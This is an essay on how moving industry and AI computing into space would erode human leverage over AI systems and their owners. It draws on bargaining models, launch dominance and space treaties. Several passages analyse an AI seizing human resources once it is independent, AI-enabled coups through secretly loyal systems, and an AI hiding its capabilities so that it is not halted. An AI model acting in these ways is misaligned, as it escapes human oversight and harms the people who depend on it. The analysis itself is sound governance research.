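People seem better protected in Thompson's model of an AI that wants their zinc. They face the worst outcome only if they can't punish the AI, they can't move to a rival's territory, and the AI cares little about the future. If any of these conditions fails, the AI has a reason to hold back. But moving industry beyond Earth weakens all three protections.

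Distance makes punishment slower and more expensive, and it gives machines a way out that few people could use. Suppose someone built a 500-tonne self-copying factory, about as heavy as the self-copying part of Freitas's 1980 probe design. Five rockets carrying 100 tonnes each could lift it, and it could then grow by itself. The same five rockets could lift a space station for about eight people, who would keep needing supplies. People could still move between rival territories on Earth, but this would hurt the AI they left only if it wanted what they produce.

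The AI's patience may not protect humans either. In the earlier example, a patient AI took 60 units of zinc every year instead of 100 at once and 20 a year after that. But suppose robots could mine the land once people were gone and produce 70 units a year. Seizing everything would then bring 100 units in the first year and 70 in each later year. That is more than 60 every year, so the AI would gain by seizing everything no matter how patient it was.

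Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them but might do great harm as a side effect, as a factory might pollute a river. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, and would try harder to find a way to pay if the harm were greater. But such an AI may not want anything they can offer. Bardi suggests that living cells might make some organic compounds better than machines could, but the AI could probably grow those cells without people's help.

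In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to trade with people or steal from them. People protect themselves by producing only enough for their own needs, so the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. Otherwise it ignores them. If ignoring people is worth half as much to the AI as trading, the AI will pay as long as a delayed delivery keeps at least half its value. If rich asteroids make ignoring people worth 95 percent as much as trading, the delivery has to keep at least 95 percent of its value. Better opportunities elsewhere therefore make the AI more likely to leave people alone, but also less likely to pay them.

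### Survival without a say

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* expects people to survive, and perhaps to live very well, but to lose nearly all of the wider future. It says a civilization from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies, and expects AIs to take almost all of them. The AIs could run humanity's small share extremely well, but computing takes matter, and people would never have enough of it to become as capable as the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, as resources ran out everywhere, that small share would also limit how long people and their civilizations could last.

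In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett objects that "disempowerment" covers very different outcomes, including a world where people get less than 1 percent of all income but live very well. If world output grew a thousandfold, 1 percent of it would be ten times what people produce today. Barnett considers a violent takeover wrong but thinks a voluntary transfer of power through law and trade would probably be good, or at least neutral. People could live on dividends, welfare, charity and jobs where customers prefer a human.

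Most of that income would depend on AIs or their owners continuing to respect people's property or give them money. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. People on a spared Earth would be in a similar position even if nobody ever harmed them. They could not stop the industry from taking Mars apart or building computers that could suffer.

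How much this matters depends partly on how much weight future people get. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* favors a long pause in AI development, because humanity might get far more of the universe by waiting, even for 1,000 years. Barnett opposes a pause because it would delay medical advances that could save billions of people alive today. Barnett thinks giving significant weight to each of the more than 10²³ people who might live in the future would make those alive now count for almost nothing. Someone who agreed with Barnett might accept a future in which people had no influence but lived well, though people would still need some way to make sure they kept living well.

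## Which people would hold the leverage

An industry beyond Earth that still depended on people would depend on some of them much more than others. Billions of people can do roughly the same work as one another, while a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and a single company launches most of what goes into orbit. The bargaining calculations so far don't account for this, because they treat humanity as one party that gives or withholds its cooperation.

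### Dependence on someone who can't be undercut

The baker and the miller also illustrate this. When the miller was the only source of flour, it sold for $7,000 although it cost $4,000 to produce. Now suppose a second mill opens with the same costs. Either miller would rather sell for $6,900 than not sell, so they undercut each other until the price reaches $4,000. The baker still can't make bread without flour, but the millers get none of the $6,000 gain. If they agree to sell only through a shared office, the price can go back up to $7,000.

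Mohseni proves a similar result for people and AI. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on the input. In the earlier example where people would lose half their baseline payoff if talks failed, each group would get 0.32 instead of 0.63, even if the AI could produce nothing without human help. A group does better only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, or if the suppliers bargain together. Unions have bargained for workers in one trade or country, but a union of everyone who could do the same remote work would have to cover much of the world.

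Mohseni also calculates what happens if a small elite controls the computing that an AI needs. The elite stays above its baseline until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI has zero alignment. Everyone else needs the AI to be highly aligned to stay above their baseline, even when it is much less independent. The example also assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict, so control of computing is not the only cause of the difference.

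Averages can hide such a gap. Suppose 1,000 people earn $50,000 each. AI then raises the incomes of the ten who control the chips to $10 million and cuts everyone else's to $20,000. Average income more than doubles, to about $120,000, even though 99 percent of people lose most of their income.

The most likely chokepoints for an industry beyond Earth are chips and launches. ASML's managers and a few governments could decide to stop selling the machines that print advanced chips, but a farmer in Kenya would have no part in that decision. Fewer people would also be able to disrupt production. Anyone can join a strike or block the gate of a data center in Texas, but very few governments and companies could send anything to the asteroid belt. As industry moved away from Earth, most people would lose both kinds of leverage well before the owners of rockets and chip factories did.

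### When rulers need fewer people

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson 2022) gave an early version of the argument that automation weakens people politically. A bulldozer makes its driver more valuable, and machines like it helped raise typical wages more than tenfold after 1820, but a machine that replaces the driver makes the driver less valuable. A fully automated economy could still share its output widely, but the people who received it would have little power to stop anyone from taking it away later. Brynjolfsson compares this to free trade, where the winners were supposed to compensate the losers and mostly didn't.

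Brynjolfsson's argument rests partly on where knowledge is kept. Nobody can own what a nurse knows, so a hospital that needs it has to pay the nurse and has some reason to listen. Once the same knowledge is in a computer, its owner can copy it, sell it or keep it from others. This difference grows with distance from Earth, because an owner could send a trained AI system to Mars by radio, but a human expert would need months of travel and then tonnes of supplies every year.

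*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to governments. It argues that governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote, but perhaps more because governments can't work without them. Even dictators need people to pay taxes, run offices and staff the police. A ruler who badly mistreats the population also risks angering the soldiers who come from it, and they can refuse orders. If AI systems earned the government's revenue, patrolled the streets and drafted the laws, these checks would disappear even if elections continued. Governments that wanted to keep people in these jobs would worry about falling behind rivals that automated the work.

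A government funded by an asteroid mine would need its citizens even less than one funded by automated factories at home, because protesters could not block the roads to the mine. Citizens could therefore lose leverage over the government. But the government could also lose leverage over the mine's owner, because it would find it harder to make the owner pay.

Oil states provide the best evidence on governments that don't need their citizens' taxes. Many countries rich in oil or minerals are poorer or less democratic than one would expect, a pattern called the resource curse. Some writers predict a similar "intelligence curse" from AI. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, overstates the analogy when it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services.

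Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither was a democracy. But from 1971 to 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think autocrats with oil spend on the population when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman's rulers did in the 1960s and 1970s. If so, Omanis benefited from their ability to revolt, even though the government hardly needed their taxes. Automated police could take away that leverage on Earth, and moving the industry to space would put it out of rebels' reach.

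Oil states show that governments can neglect people they don't need, but they are weak evidence that governments usually will. Norway has an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per person, yet it is democratic and generous to its citizens, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross (2001) compared countries and found that oil states tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that rising oil income generally did not make them more authoritarian.

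Power can also change hands suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize a country without the many supporters coups have needed until now. A president could replace soldiers, who might refuse an illegal order, with machines that obey only the president. Someone at an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to them, and those systems might later run much of the army. A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup.

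If such a group kept its computers in orbit, no local police force or mutinous army unit could reach them to unplug them. But to take over a capital, the group would still need soldiers or robots there, and opponents could fight those in the ordinary way.

### Computers that leave local politics behind

Data centers have given many people a say over AI because they need land, electricity and permits. County officials can refuse a site, and residents can protest against it. A state can tax the building, and a country can demand something in return for hosting it. The owner can move to another county, but every site on Earth has neighbors and a government. Once its computers were in orbit, the owner would have to deal with far fewer people:

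| Who wants to apply pressure | Data center on the ground | Data center in low Earth orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors and local officials | Refuse permits, protest, block roads | Almost nothing, except near a launch site |
| A US state | Tax the property, limit its electricity | Regulate what the company sells in the state |
| The US government | Court orders, police, power cuts | Court orders, license conditions, launch bans |
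| A foreign host country | Seize the site or cut its power | Refuse to let satellites transmit to its territory |
| A rival military power | Sabotage or attack it | Attack the satellites, which could leave debris |

If computing moves to orbit, the officials who license launches and radio frequencies might have more influence over AI than governors or city councils do now. Counties had no vote when the FCC approved up to a million SpaceX computing satellites in November. SpaceX launches Starship from Starbase, a Texas town of about 500 people whose mayor is a company executive.

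The US government would keep a good deal of control, because SpaceX is an American company and low Earth orbit is easy to reach. But some of its tools would work more slowly. Cutting the power to a building stops its computers within minutes, while a ban on new launches would leave existing satellites running until they wore out. If satellites last five years and their ages are evenly spread, half of the original fleet would still be working after two and a half years. For anything faster, the government would have to rely on the company to obey an order, on a remote off switch that the government had required before launch, or on weapons.

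A remote off switch would make everyone safer if AI systems stopped obeying their owners. But it would also give whoever held it more control over AI than any official has today, and Davidson and colleagues worry that this kind of control could enable a coup. Orbital computing would therefore free companies from local politics much more than from national politics, and concentrate the remaining control in a few offices in Washington.

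Other countries would lose more. A country such as Canada can now offer land and electricity for American data centers and ask for guaranteed access to AI in return. That offer is worth less if American companies can put their next data centers in orbit. A few countries might replace that leverage with launch sites. Norway, Sweden and New Zealand have open sea or empty land to their north or south, which suits launches into the permanently sunlit orbits that computing satellites would use.

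### Locking rivals out

A country or company with an early lead in space could try to keep everyone else from catching up. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate what that would cost. Everett Dolman argued in his 2002 book *Astropolitik* that control of Earth's orbit brings power on the ground, but Stone and colleagues know of no earlier estimate of the cost of locking others out.

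The peaceful method is to occupy scarce sites first. Only a limited number of satellites can safely share the orbits with permanent sunlight, and only a few places near the Moon's poles have nearly constant light close to ice. A first mover that filled the best orbits with data centers and claimed the best lunar sites could add about $49 billion to $73 billion, or 5 to 7 percent, to the roughly $1 trillion a rival would already have to spend to establish a presence in space.

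This is more a nuisance than a barrier. A rival whose resources doubled every year could afford the extra cost after four or five weeks of growth. At 2 percent growth a year, it would take two and a half to three and a half years. International law also restricts claims to land in space, though a machine that already occupies a site is hard to move.

Using force would cost more but could achieve far more. The first mover would put weapons in orbit to destroy other countries' rockets during launch. Stone and colleagues estimate that such a system would cost about $150 billion to $390 billion to set up and $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion to run for 20 years. The running cost averages $30 billion to $80 billion a year, less than a tenth of US military spending. The United States is already planning a similar system for missile defense, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion over 20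 years.

Those estimates assume that rivals launch only from today's fixed sites, and a first mover that could afford the system might still fail to keep anyone out. Rivals could launch more rockets than it could stop, attack the weapons themselves, or threaten war on Earth. (An earlier study by the same research group found that deliberately filling orbits with debris would not work.)

The threat of war is probably the most serious obstacle, and asymmetric habitability makes it stronger because the first mover could move its factories off Earth but not its population. Destroying a Chinese or Russian rocket would be an act of war against a country with nuclear weapons, and American cities would be exposed to retaliation however much industry the United States had on the Moon. The threat would do less to deter a leader who cared little about the population, and less still to deter an AI system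 that had no people to lose.

Stone and colleagues estimate about a 5 percent chance that lock-out by force leads to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else without effective opposition. They give about 85 percent to a large lead that a well-funded rival could still overcome, with lock-out adding only a little to that lead, and the remaining 10 percent to a future where power in space reflects power on Earth.

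The last figure looks low. Space accounts for only about 0.6 percent of the world economy, and most of that is services to people on the ground, such as communications and navigation. If industry beyond Earth stays small for decades, the strongest countries on Earth will probably be the strongest in space for the same reasons. But even the 5 percent deserves attention, because a decisive advantage might be permanent.

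### American launch dominance

Launch is the obvious chokepoint for a country that wants to keep others out of space, and most of the world's launch capacity is already American. In 2025 SpaceX carried 2,330 tonnes to orbit and everyone else combined carried 537, according to Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026).

Starship could raise the American share to around 99 percent, according to Forethought's November podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026). If other launchers stayed at 537 tonnes a year, Starship would need about 530 flights a year, carrying 100 tonnes each, to reach that share by itself. Regulators have cleared about 145 a year, enough for about 96 percent. The forecast therefore depends on Starship working well, but not on the thousands of flights that SpaceX wants for orbital computing.

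Parrack and Davidson discuss whether the United States could use this lead to "pull up the ladder" behind it. Parrack expects it to build the ability to lock rivals out but refrain from using it. The ability would still bring influence, as in Posen's concept of command of the commons. They also discuss whether a lead in space could make up for China's faster growth on Earth, and how the prospect of a space race might shape a bargain between the two countries even if the race never happens.

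The podcast lists not having to launch material from Earth as one advantage of moving early. Once a mine on the Moon can make its own robots, closing the launch sites would no longer hurt it but would still keep newcomers out. People on Earth could then no longer restrain industry in space by controlling launch, but that industry's owners could use launch control to protect their position.

American dominance would also give most Americans little leverage. One company, SpaceX, owns most of the rockets, the president would command any weapons, and a few agencies issue the licenses. Even the US government can be vulnerable to the company that controls the rockets, as it was during its 2025 quarrel with Musk.

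### Why leverage might stay spread out

International Business Times' *5 Biggest Competitors Challenging SpaceX's Dominance of the Space Industry in 2026* (2026) includes Blue Origin and Rocket Lab among the competitors gaining ground as the market grows. Both companies are American, although Rocket Lab launches mostly from New Zealand. They could end Washington's dependence on Musk without giving other governments more control.

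China, Russia, India, Japan and Europe can also reach orbit, and they might need only a small share of launches to compete. SpaceX's competitors launched 537 tonnes in 2025, slightly more than the 500 tonnes of the self-copying factory imagined earlier, though sending it beyond low orbit would take extra fuel. If such a factory could be built, a country that launched one a year after the leader would not fall further behind in relative terms as long as both grew equally fast. The leader's larger share of launches would matter little unless the leader stopped the rival's rocket.

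SpaceX's lead isn't certain to grow, either. Kadoa counts 1,683 tonnes launched by November 14 this year, a pace about 17 percent below last year's. The slowdown could be a pause before Starship takes over, but it leaves the 99 percent figure uncertain.

Cheaper launches would let more people put factories in orbit. Lifting a 500-tonne factory to low orbit would cost about $750 million at today's $1,500 per kilogram and $100 million at $200. Small countries and thousands of wealthy individuals could afford the lower price. But most of them would have to buy the launch from SpaceX or a rival, which could refuse to sell it.

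Share ownership might spread both income and control. SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares in June, so pension savers can now own part of the largest launch company. They would share in the profits from space even if nobody needed their work. Their influence over the company is much more limited, because founders of technology companies often keep shares with extra votes. Shareholders also rely on courts to enforce their claims. Courts can protect them fairly well while the company's managers and customers live on Earth, but only weakly against an independent industry that ignores court rulings.

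Voters are a better reason for optimism. The US government doesn't need retired people's work, yet about a third of federal spending goes to Social Security and Medicare, which mainly support older Americans. Retired people vote in large numbers, and younger people expect to grow old themselves. The United States also stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and has since fought wars with a much smaller share of its population, but it has not taken the vote away from people it no longer needs as soldiers.

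*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios such as the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Interruptions seem likely, because people losing their jobs and political power could still vote and strike for some years, and they might do so to slow automation or demand a share of its profits. Kulveit and colleagues reply to a version of this objection by arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make resistance harder. That is plausible, but resistance could still succeed.

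Mohseni answers the argument from institutions by saying that somebody has to enforce them. If people control the AI, everyone else depends on how much those people care about them, which Mohseni calls "the alignment question, asked of people." Retired voters and civilians kept their rights under governments that still relied on human judges, police and soldiers, some of whom would have refused to help take those rights away. No country has yet tested whether voting rights can survive without people in those roles.

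## What space law lets states control today

Voters who want to restrain an industry beyond Earth have to act through their governments, which already have considerable legal power over it. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its companies do in space and keeps authority over the spacecraft it registers. Diplomats wrote these rules when nearly all spacecraft belonged to governments and were built on Earth, so the rules suit a satellite much better than a factory that builds copies of itself.

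### The treaties

The basic rules are in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 115 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Under Article II, no state may claim a planet, moon or asteroid by occupation, use or any other means (United Nations, 2002).

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for all "national activities" in space, including those of companies, which they must authorize and continually supervise. If a mining company breaks the treaty, its government is responsible. This is unusual, because states don't normally answer for the conduct of private citizens.

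Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction and control over it, even on another world, and being there does not change who owns it. An American court could therefore order a company to switch off an American-registered machine on Mars, and no other government could lawfully seize the machine.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty gives states a right to visit one another's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, if they give reasonable notice and allow visits in return. It doesn't cover satellites, so it gives nobody access to an orbital data center. Distance also weakens the right. A state can leave the treaty on one year's notice, and an inspector would need about 16 months to reach Ceres, so the state could be out of the treaty before the inspector arrived.

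The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases and weapons tests on other worlds. It doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit, such as interceptors a first mover might use to lock out rivals, but firing them at another country's rocket would normally violate the UN Charter.

The Liability Convention of 1972 makes "launching States" liable for damage caused by their space objects. A launching State is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One object can have several launching States, and a victim can demand full compensation from any of them. They are liable for damage on the ground whether or not they were at fault, but for damage in space only if they were. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and received C$3 million. If negotiations don't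 settle a claim within a year, either side can demand a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound.

The 1975 Registration Convention requires a launching State to record each object and give the UN its orbit and "general function." For a self-copying factory, a phrase such as "mineral processing" might be enough to meet the "general function" requirement.

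As Marcuzzi and Terzi point out, the Outer Space Treaty has no enforcement mechanism. A government that thinks another has broken the rules can ask for talks, complain publicly or retaliate on Earth.

### Launch and radio licenses

Governments supervise companies in space mainly through licenses. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and checks whether the cargo threatens safety, national security or foreign policy. American companies also need its approval to launch abroad, so Rocket Lab gets FAA licenses for its flights from New Zealand. But the FAA has little authority over what a spacecraft does between launch and reentry. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorizing new kinds of activity in space, because no agency clearly had that job.

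Spacecraft also need radio frequencies. Governments file their companies' plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and later filers generally have to work around earlier ones. This encourages filing early and for more satellites than needed. China has filed for about 200,000 satellites, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*. To discourage hoarding, the ITU gives an operator seven years to get its first satellite working. Within two years of that deadline, the operator must have deployed 10 percent of the network, within five years half, and within seven years all of it.

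The FCC set the same schedule for SpaceX's million computing satellites, so half of them must be in orbit by November 2038 (Marcia Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). In its application, SpaceX called the network a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization," meaning one that can use all the Sun's power (quoted in the FCC's 2026 request for public comments). The FCC approved the application in less than ten months.

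The FCC's review was narrow. In July, DarkSky International and two other groups used their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) to request a study of the combined environmental effects of all such networks. According to Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026), they also wanted the FCC to stop considering applications in the meantime. In November, the FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society objected that no other licensing agency can take astronomy into account.

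More applications are coming. Smith cites a list of nine companies planning orbital data centers, five of them American. Starcloud has asked the FCC to approve 88,000 satellites, according to AAS's *Data centers*. So far the FCC has approved only SpaceX's plan.

The FCC's power over satellites comes from their use of radio. ITU rules don't cover lasers, which many satellites already use to communicate with one another. An industry in the asteroid belt that used only lasers would need no radio frequencies, so governments would lose one of their few regular reasons to examine its plans.

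### Who owns what a company digs up

The Outer Space Treaty bans claims to celestial bodies but doesn't mention material removed from them. In 2015, Congress gave American citizens the right to own and sell what they extract. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. Supporters compare mining in space to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The comparison is weaker for a small asteroid, because a company could dig up the whole thing and own all of its material without ever owning the asteroid itself.

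The Artemis Accords, a set of political commitments the United States launched in 2020, support the American view. Signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" (quoted in Astralytical, *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*). By late September, 76 countries had signed (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*). China is promoting a rival framework built around its planned lunar research station.

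The Accords also provide for safety zones, areas where one operator's work could interfere with another's. Signatories agree to announce their zones and to coordinate before working in each other's. A zone should match the needs of the work, end when the work ends and leave access free. Critics fear that zones will become de facto land claims. The risk seems modest for a six-month drilling project on the Moon. But a self-copying factory might never stop working, and its zone could reasonably cover the whole surface of an asteroid a few hundred meters across.

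The Moon Agreement of 1979 takes a very different approach, making the natural resources of the Moon, asteroids and other planets "the common heritage of mankind." When mining is about to become feasible, the agreement's parties have to set up an international system to govern it and share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploration. The parties can also inspect one another's stations without offering access in return.

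Few countries have accepted these terms. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 17 parties to the *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*, plus a doubtful entry for Colombia. The United States, Russia and China are not among them. France and India signed in the early 1980s but never ratified, and Saudi Arabia left in January 2024.

Diplomats are negotiating principles on space resources in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which works by consensus. In April, its working group on the subject agreed to hold up to six extra meetings and aim for agreement by 2027 (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*). The group published a consolidated draft in September, after choosing among or combining many competing phrases. Ünüvar (2026) writes in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* that the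 principles may well become the foundation of international law on space resources. But they won't be binding, so a government could accept them and still license a mine that other countries thought violated them.

### A self-copying factory on an asteroid

Suppose a Luxembourg company buys five Starship flights, launching from Texas, to send a 500-tonne self-copying factory to an asteroid. Luxembourg has to authorize and supervise the project because one of its companies is running it. The company needs a mining permit under Luxembourg's 2017 space resources law, and SpaceX needs FAA licenses for the launches.

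The United States is a launching State because the rockets leave from its territory. It could therefore owe compensation for damage the factory causes decades later, although it has no direct say in how the company runs the factory. Luxembourg may be a launching State too, but lawyers disagree about whether a state "procures" a launch when one of its companies buys it. If both qualify, they have to agree which one registers the factory and so keeps jurisdiction over it.

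The company owns the factory, and under Luxembourg law it can own the metal the factory extracts and, presumably, whatever the factory makes from that metal. A court in a country that rejects private ownership of space resources might disagree, but this would matter only if the company tried to sell something there.

Then the factory copies itself, and the copy contains nothing from Earth:

| Question | Original factory | Copy made entirely on the asteroid |
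|---|---|---|
| Which state has to supervise it? | Luxembourg | Luxembourg, as long as the company runs it |
| Which state has to register it? | The United States or Luxembourg | Probably none |
| Which state has jurisdiction over it? | The state that registered it | Unclear, but Luxembourg can give orders to the company |
| Which state pays if it damages a satellite? | A launching State, if at fault | Unclear, because it may have no launching State |

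The gaps arise because registration and liability depend on a launch. Only a launching State can register an object, and nobody launched the copy. If the copy contained chips from Earth, a lawyer could argue that at least the chips are still parts of a launched object, since the treaties count components as space objects.

The answer might change if the copy flew to another asteroid. The Registration Convention applies to objects launched "into Earth orbit or beyond" and doesn't require the launch to start on Earth. But the copy would have a launching State only if a state had launched it or procured the launch, or if the company's factory counted as a state's "facility." No court has ruled on this.

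Article VI gives governments their strongest legal means of control. It depends on who is acting rather than where the machine came from, so it would apply to the thousandth copy as well as the first. The company could try to avoid strict rules by moving to a more lenient country, as shipowners do when they register under foreign flags. That country would then have to supervise the factories, but the United States would remain a launching State for the original.

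Article VI helps much less if no company is in charge. If AI systems ran the copies for their own purposes after the company had dissolved, there might be no "national activity" for any state to supervise. Other governments could blame Luxembourg for supervising the original badly, but that wouldn't stop the factories.

The Moon Agreement avoids part of this problem. Its parties keep jurisdiction over "their" equipment and installations on a celestial body, whether or not anyone launched them. But neither Luxembourg nor the United States has joined.

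### Antarctica and the deep seabed

Countries have long governed some nearly empty parts of Earth by agreement. In Antarctica, where about 1,000 people spend the winter, the 1959 treaty put seven countries' territorial claims on hold. The 29 countries that make decisions under it can send inspectors to any station at any time without an invitation or advance notice, though inspectors usually give some warning. The Outer Space Treaty grants a weaker right of inspection.

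Governments have carried out dozens of these inspections since the 1960s. They have mostly found ordinary problems such as badly stored waste, and a critical report is usually the only penalty. A 1991 protocol bans mining, so there is no mining revenue to share. From 2048, any of the 29 countries can call for a conference to review that protocol.

The system is under some strain. In 2024, members of the British Parliament heard evidence that Russian ships might be looking for oil off Antarctica, though Russia says its surveys are scientific. China and Russia have repeatedly blocked new marine reserves in the surrounding ocean, which require consensus. Still, the ban on mining has held, probably in part because mining there has never looked profitable.

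The seabed beyond national jurisdiction is a harder test because companies want to mine it. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, its minerals are the common heritage of humanity, and the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica decides who may extract them. Each company needs a state to sponsor it. Under the original scheme, the company must also propose an area big enough for two mines of equal value, and the Authority reserves one half for developing countries or its own mining arm. The company has good reason to divide the area fairly because it doesn't know which half it will get.

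The International Seabed Authority can inspect mining installations, fine companies and cancel their contracts. By mid-2025 it had issued about 30 exploration contracts but had not finished its rules for commercial mining, including how much revenue companies should share. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea already sets payments for production on a country's continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. The country pays nothing for the first five years, then 1 percent of the value of production, rising by one percentage point a year to 7 percent. For a site producing $1 billion a year, the country would owe $10 million in the sixth year and $70 million a year from the twelfth.

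The main threat to this system comes from the United States, which never joined the convention. A 1980 American law allows the government to license American companies to mine the international seabed, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up this licensing. Within days, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a license through its American subsidiary. Its other subsidiaries held exploration contracts from the Authority. The Authority objected, but it has no ships that could stop a mining vessel.

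Its members also have another kind of leverage, because they can refuse to buy or process the metal. That could badly hurt a seabed mine, which has to sell what it digs up, but it would do much less to an asteroid factory that used its metal to build more factories.

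## Agreements that could preserve human leverage

Governments could write new agreements for machines that today's treaties don't suit. These agreements could, for example, limit how fast a self-copying factory grows or give everyone a share of its profits. But people have little reason to trust an agreement if the other side will one day be strong enough to ignore it.

### The commitment problem

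A party growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that this commitment problem can cause war even between governments that agree about who would win. The declining state attacks because it expects worse terms the longer it waits. Robert Powell added in 2006 that the danger comes from large, fast shifts in power. When power shifts slowly, the rising side can compensate for each small shift with a small concession.

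Mohseni applies this to AI in a two-period model. People and an AI first share output under an agreement. People can then either halt the move to a more capable and independent AI and keep that agreement, or allow the move and bargain again from a weaker position. They halt it if they expect the later bargain to give them less than they have now, even if both sides could have gained from continuing.

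Suppose people and the AI each get 50 units a year. An independent industry beyond Earth would raise the total from 100 to 1,000, but people could then enforce a claim to only 30. The AI promises them 100, which would double what they have now and leave the AI with 900. But once it was independent, the AI could cut people to 30. If people foresee this, they will halt the project and keep their 50, and nobody will produce the additional 900 units.

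The AI can't easily pay them in advance either. Letting the project go ahead would cost people 20 units a year, and at 5 percent interest a permanent loss of 20 a year is equivalent to losing 400 now, which is everything the AI earns in eight years. It could borrow the 400 only if a lender could collect from an industry that was out of reach.

A penalty for breaking the promise would solve the problem if it still worked after the AI became independent. The AI would gain 70 units a year by cutting what people receive from 100 units to 30, so it would keep its promise if the penalty were larger than that gain.

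People would also do best to settle the terms early, while they can still halt the project. At that stage, each side has 50 if talks fail, and an even split of the extra 900 would give each 500. After independence, people can get only 30. But a promise of 500 is harder to enforce than a promise of 100, because the AI would gain 470 by breaking it rather than 70. If people have only weak means of enforcement, they might do better to ask for less.

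Partial alignment can make the problem worse. In an example that Mohseni computed, people halt more often when the AI is moderately aligned than when it is not aligned at all. A moderately aligned AI treats them better at first, so they have more to lose in the later bargain. The problem disappears only when alignment is close to perfect.

People also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to look weak, whether or not it is aligned. In Mohseni's model, the AI hides its ability if it would lose less by hiding than the value of continuing times the chance of going undetected. If continuing is worth 100 units and tests catch 60 percent of attempts to hide, the AI hides whenever it would lose less than 40 units by doing so. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

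### Seven arrangements compared

An agreement is worth more to people if it preserves leverage that would last even after industry beyond Earth could operate without them. Its value also depends on who would hold that leverage and what people would have to give up for it.

| Arrangement | Leverage it preserves | Who holds it | After the industry is independent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring AI's dependence on people | None directly, but it gives warning | Regulators, and voters if the results are public | Confirms that the leverage is gone | Audits and tests |
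| Joint control of launches and chips | Ability to withhold supplies | The governments in the group | Mostly ends | Delays and vetoes |
| Inspection beyond Earth | Ability to detect violations and stop them | Whoever commands the inspectors | Can last if inspectors are already there and can use force | Equipment and loss of secrecy at every site |
| Limits on self-copying industry | Time to inspect and respond | Governments that issue licenses | Lasts only if someone can stop violators | Slower growth |
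| Limits on leaving the solar system | A say over resources around other stars | Governments that control departures | Ends once a fast probe has left | Little now, perhaps a great deal later |
| Shares or dividends for everyone | A claim on income, and perhaps votes | Citizens or fund managers | Lasts as long as someone enforces ownership | Less profit for other owners |
| Required human settlers or supervisors | Ability to refuse work | The workers | Ends if machines can bypass them | Life support and danger to the workers |

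### Measuring dependence and controlling supplies

Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labor, chips and power that AI systems use still requires people. The volume of trade would be a poor guide, because an industry that had secretly built its own chip plant could keep buying chips from Earth to look dependent. An industry is dependent only if it has no substitute for what it buys. Nearly all complex cells have mitochondria, but Mohseni cites a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost them after it acquired another way to do the job it still needed them for.

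A regulator could test whether an operator has substitutes for what people supply by making it run a site for six months without deliveries or human help. If most of the machines kept working, people would know that an embargo had become a weak threat. But the test would also show the operator which parts it still had to learn to make.

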